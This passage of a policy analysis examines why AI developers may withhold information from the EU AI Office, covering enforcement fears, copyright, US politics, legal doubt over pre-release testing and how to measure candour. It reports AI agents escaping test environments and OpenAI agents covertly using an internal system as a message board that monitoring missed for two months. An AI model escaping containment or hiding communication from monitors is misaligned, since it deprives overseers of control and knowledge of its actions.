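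A shortage of staff could also reduce disclosure for a reason unrelated to security. An office with few investigators is less likely to discover what a developer hides, so developers risk less by staying silent. In the EPA data, facilities that faced more inspections generally disclosed more.

The AI Office can partly make up for its small size by using information from insiders. Help Net Security describes an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others who work with developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public can't use the Office's complaints form to report a developer for neglecting its duties on general-purpose models. If developers become more forthcoming, the reason may be the risk that an insider will report them first, rather than the fines.

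### Incidents before release

Developers run their most dangerous tests before they release a model, and whether the AI Act applies at that stage is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the reporting rules. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act, also say that the current rules don't cover testing.

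The Commission disagrees, at least once a model escapes. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

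Even under the Commission's interpretation, developers may have no duty to report near misses. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's computer. The company has learned that its containment failed, which a safety regulator would want to know, but the model hasn't affected the EU market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

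The exemption is also less clear in the Hugging Face case than he suggests. He mentions only an unreleased model, but OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had begun giving Sol to trusted partners in June, so a court might have to decide whether the exemption covers tests that combine a released model with an unreleased one, and whether a limited release counts as a release.

Signing the Code may have created further duties. In April, when Anthropic had not released Mythos in Europe, Regnier said that the Code obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). But a company can assess a risk without handing over the model or reporting every failed test.

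OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission, despite doubt about what the Act covers. That doubt could still explain why the Commission first read about some incidents in the press. It may also strengthen the fear of enforcement, because a company that reports an incident under the Act risks appearing to accept that the Act covers its internal tests. Its lawyers might advise it to say nothing even if the incident was harmless.

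The answers to the Commission's November questions could help distinguish between these explanations. If the unreported incidents mostly involved unreleased models, doubt about the law would be a plausible cause. If the companies reported minor incidents with unreleased models but left out serious ones, fear of punishment would be a more likely cause.

Küsters' account of a talk by OpenAI staff also supports Virkkunen's suggestion that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. OpenAI's agents had been using an internal software system as a message board, and its monitoring didn't detect this. Staff found the board about two months later while dealing with an unrelated outage. OpenAI couldn't have reported it during those two months, whatever the penalties for disclosure or silence.

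### How the explanations fare

In the table below, "against" means that an explanation would have led us to expect something else.

| What happened | Enforcement exposure | Secrecy and copyright | US pressure and politics | Security and capacity | Doubt about scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers hesitated over training-data summaries | Possible | Fits | Possible | Against | Against |
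| The UK Institute tested Mythos Preview before any EU body | Fits | No bearing | Possible | Fits | Possible |
| OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber model in May | Against | No bearing | Against | Against | No bearing |
| ENISA waited until September for Mythos | Against | No bearing | Fits | Possible | No bearing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before announcing their incidents | Against | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing | Against |
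| Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to US bodies but not the UK Institute | Against | No bearing | Fits | Against | No bearing |
| The Commission learned of some incidents from the press | Fits | Possible | No bearing | No bearing | Fits |

The UK Institute's early access to Mythos Preview is the most striking evidence for the enforcement explanation, but the Institute's experience explains that access at least as well. Doubt about the law explains why the Commission couldn't demand the model, but not why Anthropic preferred the UK Institute, which had no right to it either.

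The entries marked "against" under enforcement exposure show that exposure alone does not explain why developers held back. Developers sometimes offered information or models to an authority that could punish them, or would soon be able to, and withheld models from bodies that had no such power. Fear of punishment may still have made them less frank. For example, Anthropic could have needed Washington's permission to share Mythos and also welcomed the delay.

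The seven rows also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Three of them concern versions of Mythos, so one company's unusual relationship with its government heavily influences the table. The report about Mythos 5.1, one of the better pieces of evidence against the enforcement explanation, is unconfirmed.

On this evidence, developers probably had different reasons for withholding different things. Copyright and secrecy best explain the thin summaries of training data. Capacity and US government decisions largely explain who got Mythos and when. The missing incident reports are the most relevant to candour about safety, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether fear of enforcement, legal doubt or ignorance explains their absence.

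### Large and small developers

Bertuzzi reported that larger providers were hesitant in March while some smaller ones were forthcoming. Several explanations fit this difference, so it doesn't show which is correct. Large developers are more attractive targets for copyright lawsuits and have more methods that competitors would like to copy. They are also more likely to have unreleased models and to attract the attention of the US government. A small developer may have less to hide, or may value the Office's help in understanding the rules.

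The threat of enforcement could also explain why large developers were more cautious than small ones, but only if large developers thought they were more likely to face a case. If only the size of the fine mattered, small developers should have been at least as cautious, because the maximum fine can be a larger share of their turnover.

### Access and candour

Several rows in the table are about access to models, which is a poor measure of candour. A developer can let an authority test a model without disclosing the failures its own staff have found, or describe those failures in full while withholding the model. Anthropic gave the Commission some information about Mythos in April, months before any EU body could test it, but how much is not public.

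Access also depends on who asks for it and what they can do with it. Days after Mythos 5.1 was reportedly released without a test by the UK Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic would seem less open that month if judged by its treatment of the UK Institute, but more open if judged by its promises to evaluators.

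Even an authority with full access may miss the choices behind a developer's results. Martino Lena argues that the Code of Practice specifies when developers should disclose information but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant. A developer can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little. She gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI partly disclosed it. A developer that counted refusals as failures could report much less danger from the same test, and an official who saw only the final score wouldn't know why.

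### What a rise after August would mean

More information has probably reached the AI Office since August. Mätzler says supervision was "very cooperative" before the Office began sending formal requests. According to AFP, the Commission says its rules have forced providers to hand over information, though Regnier gave no details.

Because the law now compels developers to share some of this information, a rise in disclosure wouldn't show that they had become more willing to share it. Suppose a developer volunteers 40 documents in July. In September the Office demands 50, and the developer hands over all of them and volunteers 10 more. The Office receives 60 documents in September, up from 40 in July, but the number volunteered falls from 40 to 10. This fall doesn't prove that the developer has become more secretive either, because it might have volunteered 30 of the demanded documents anyway.

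Incident reports have the same problem, and a rise in their number may also reflect only more incidents or better monitoring. A more informative measure would be how often developers report failures that nobody outside the company knew about and no rule clearly required them to disclose, and how soon after discovery they report them.
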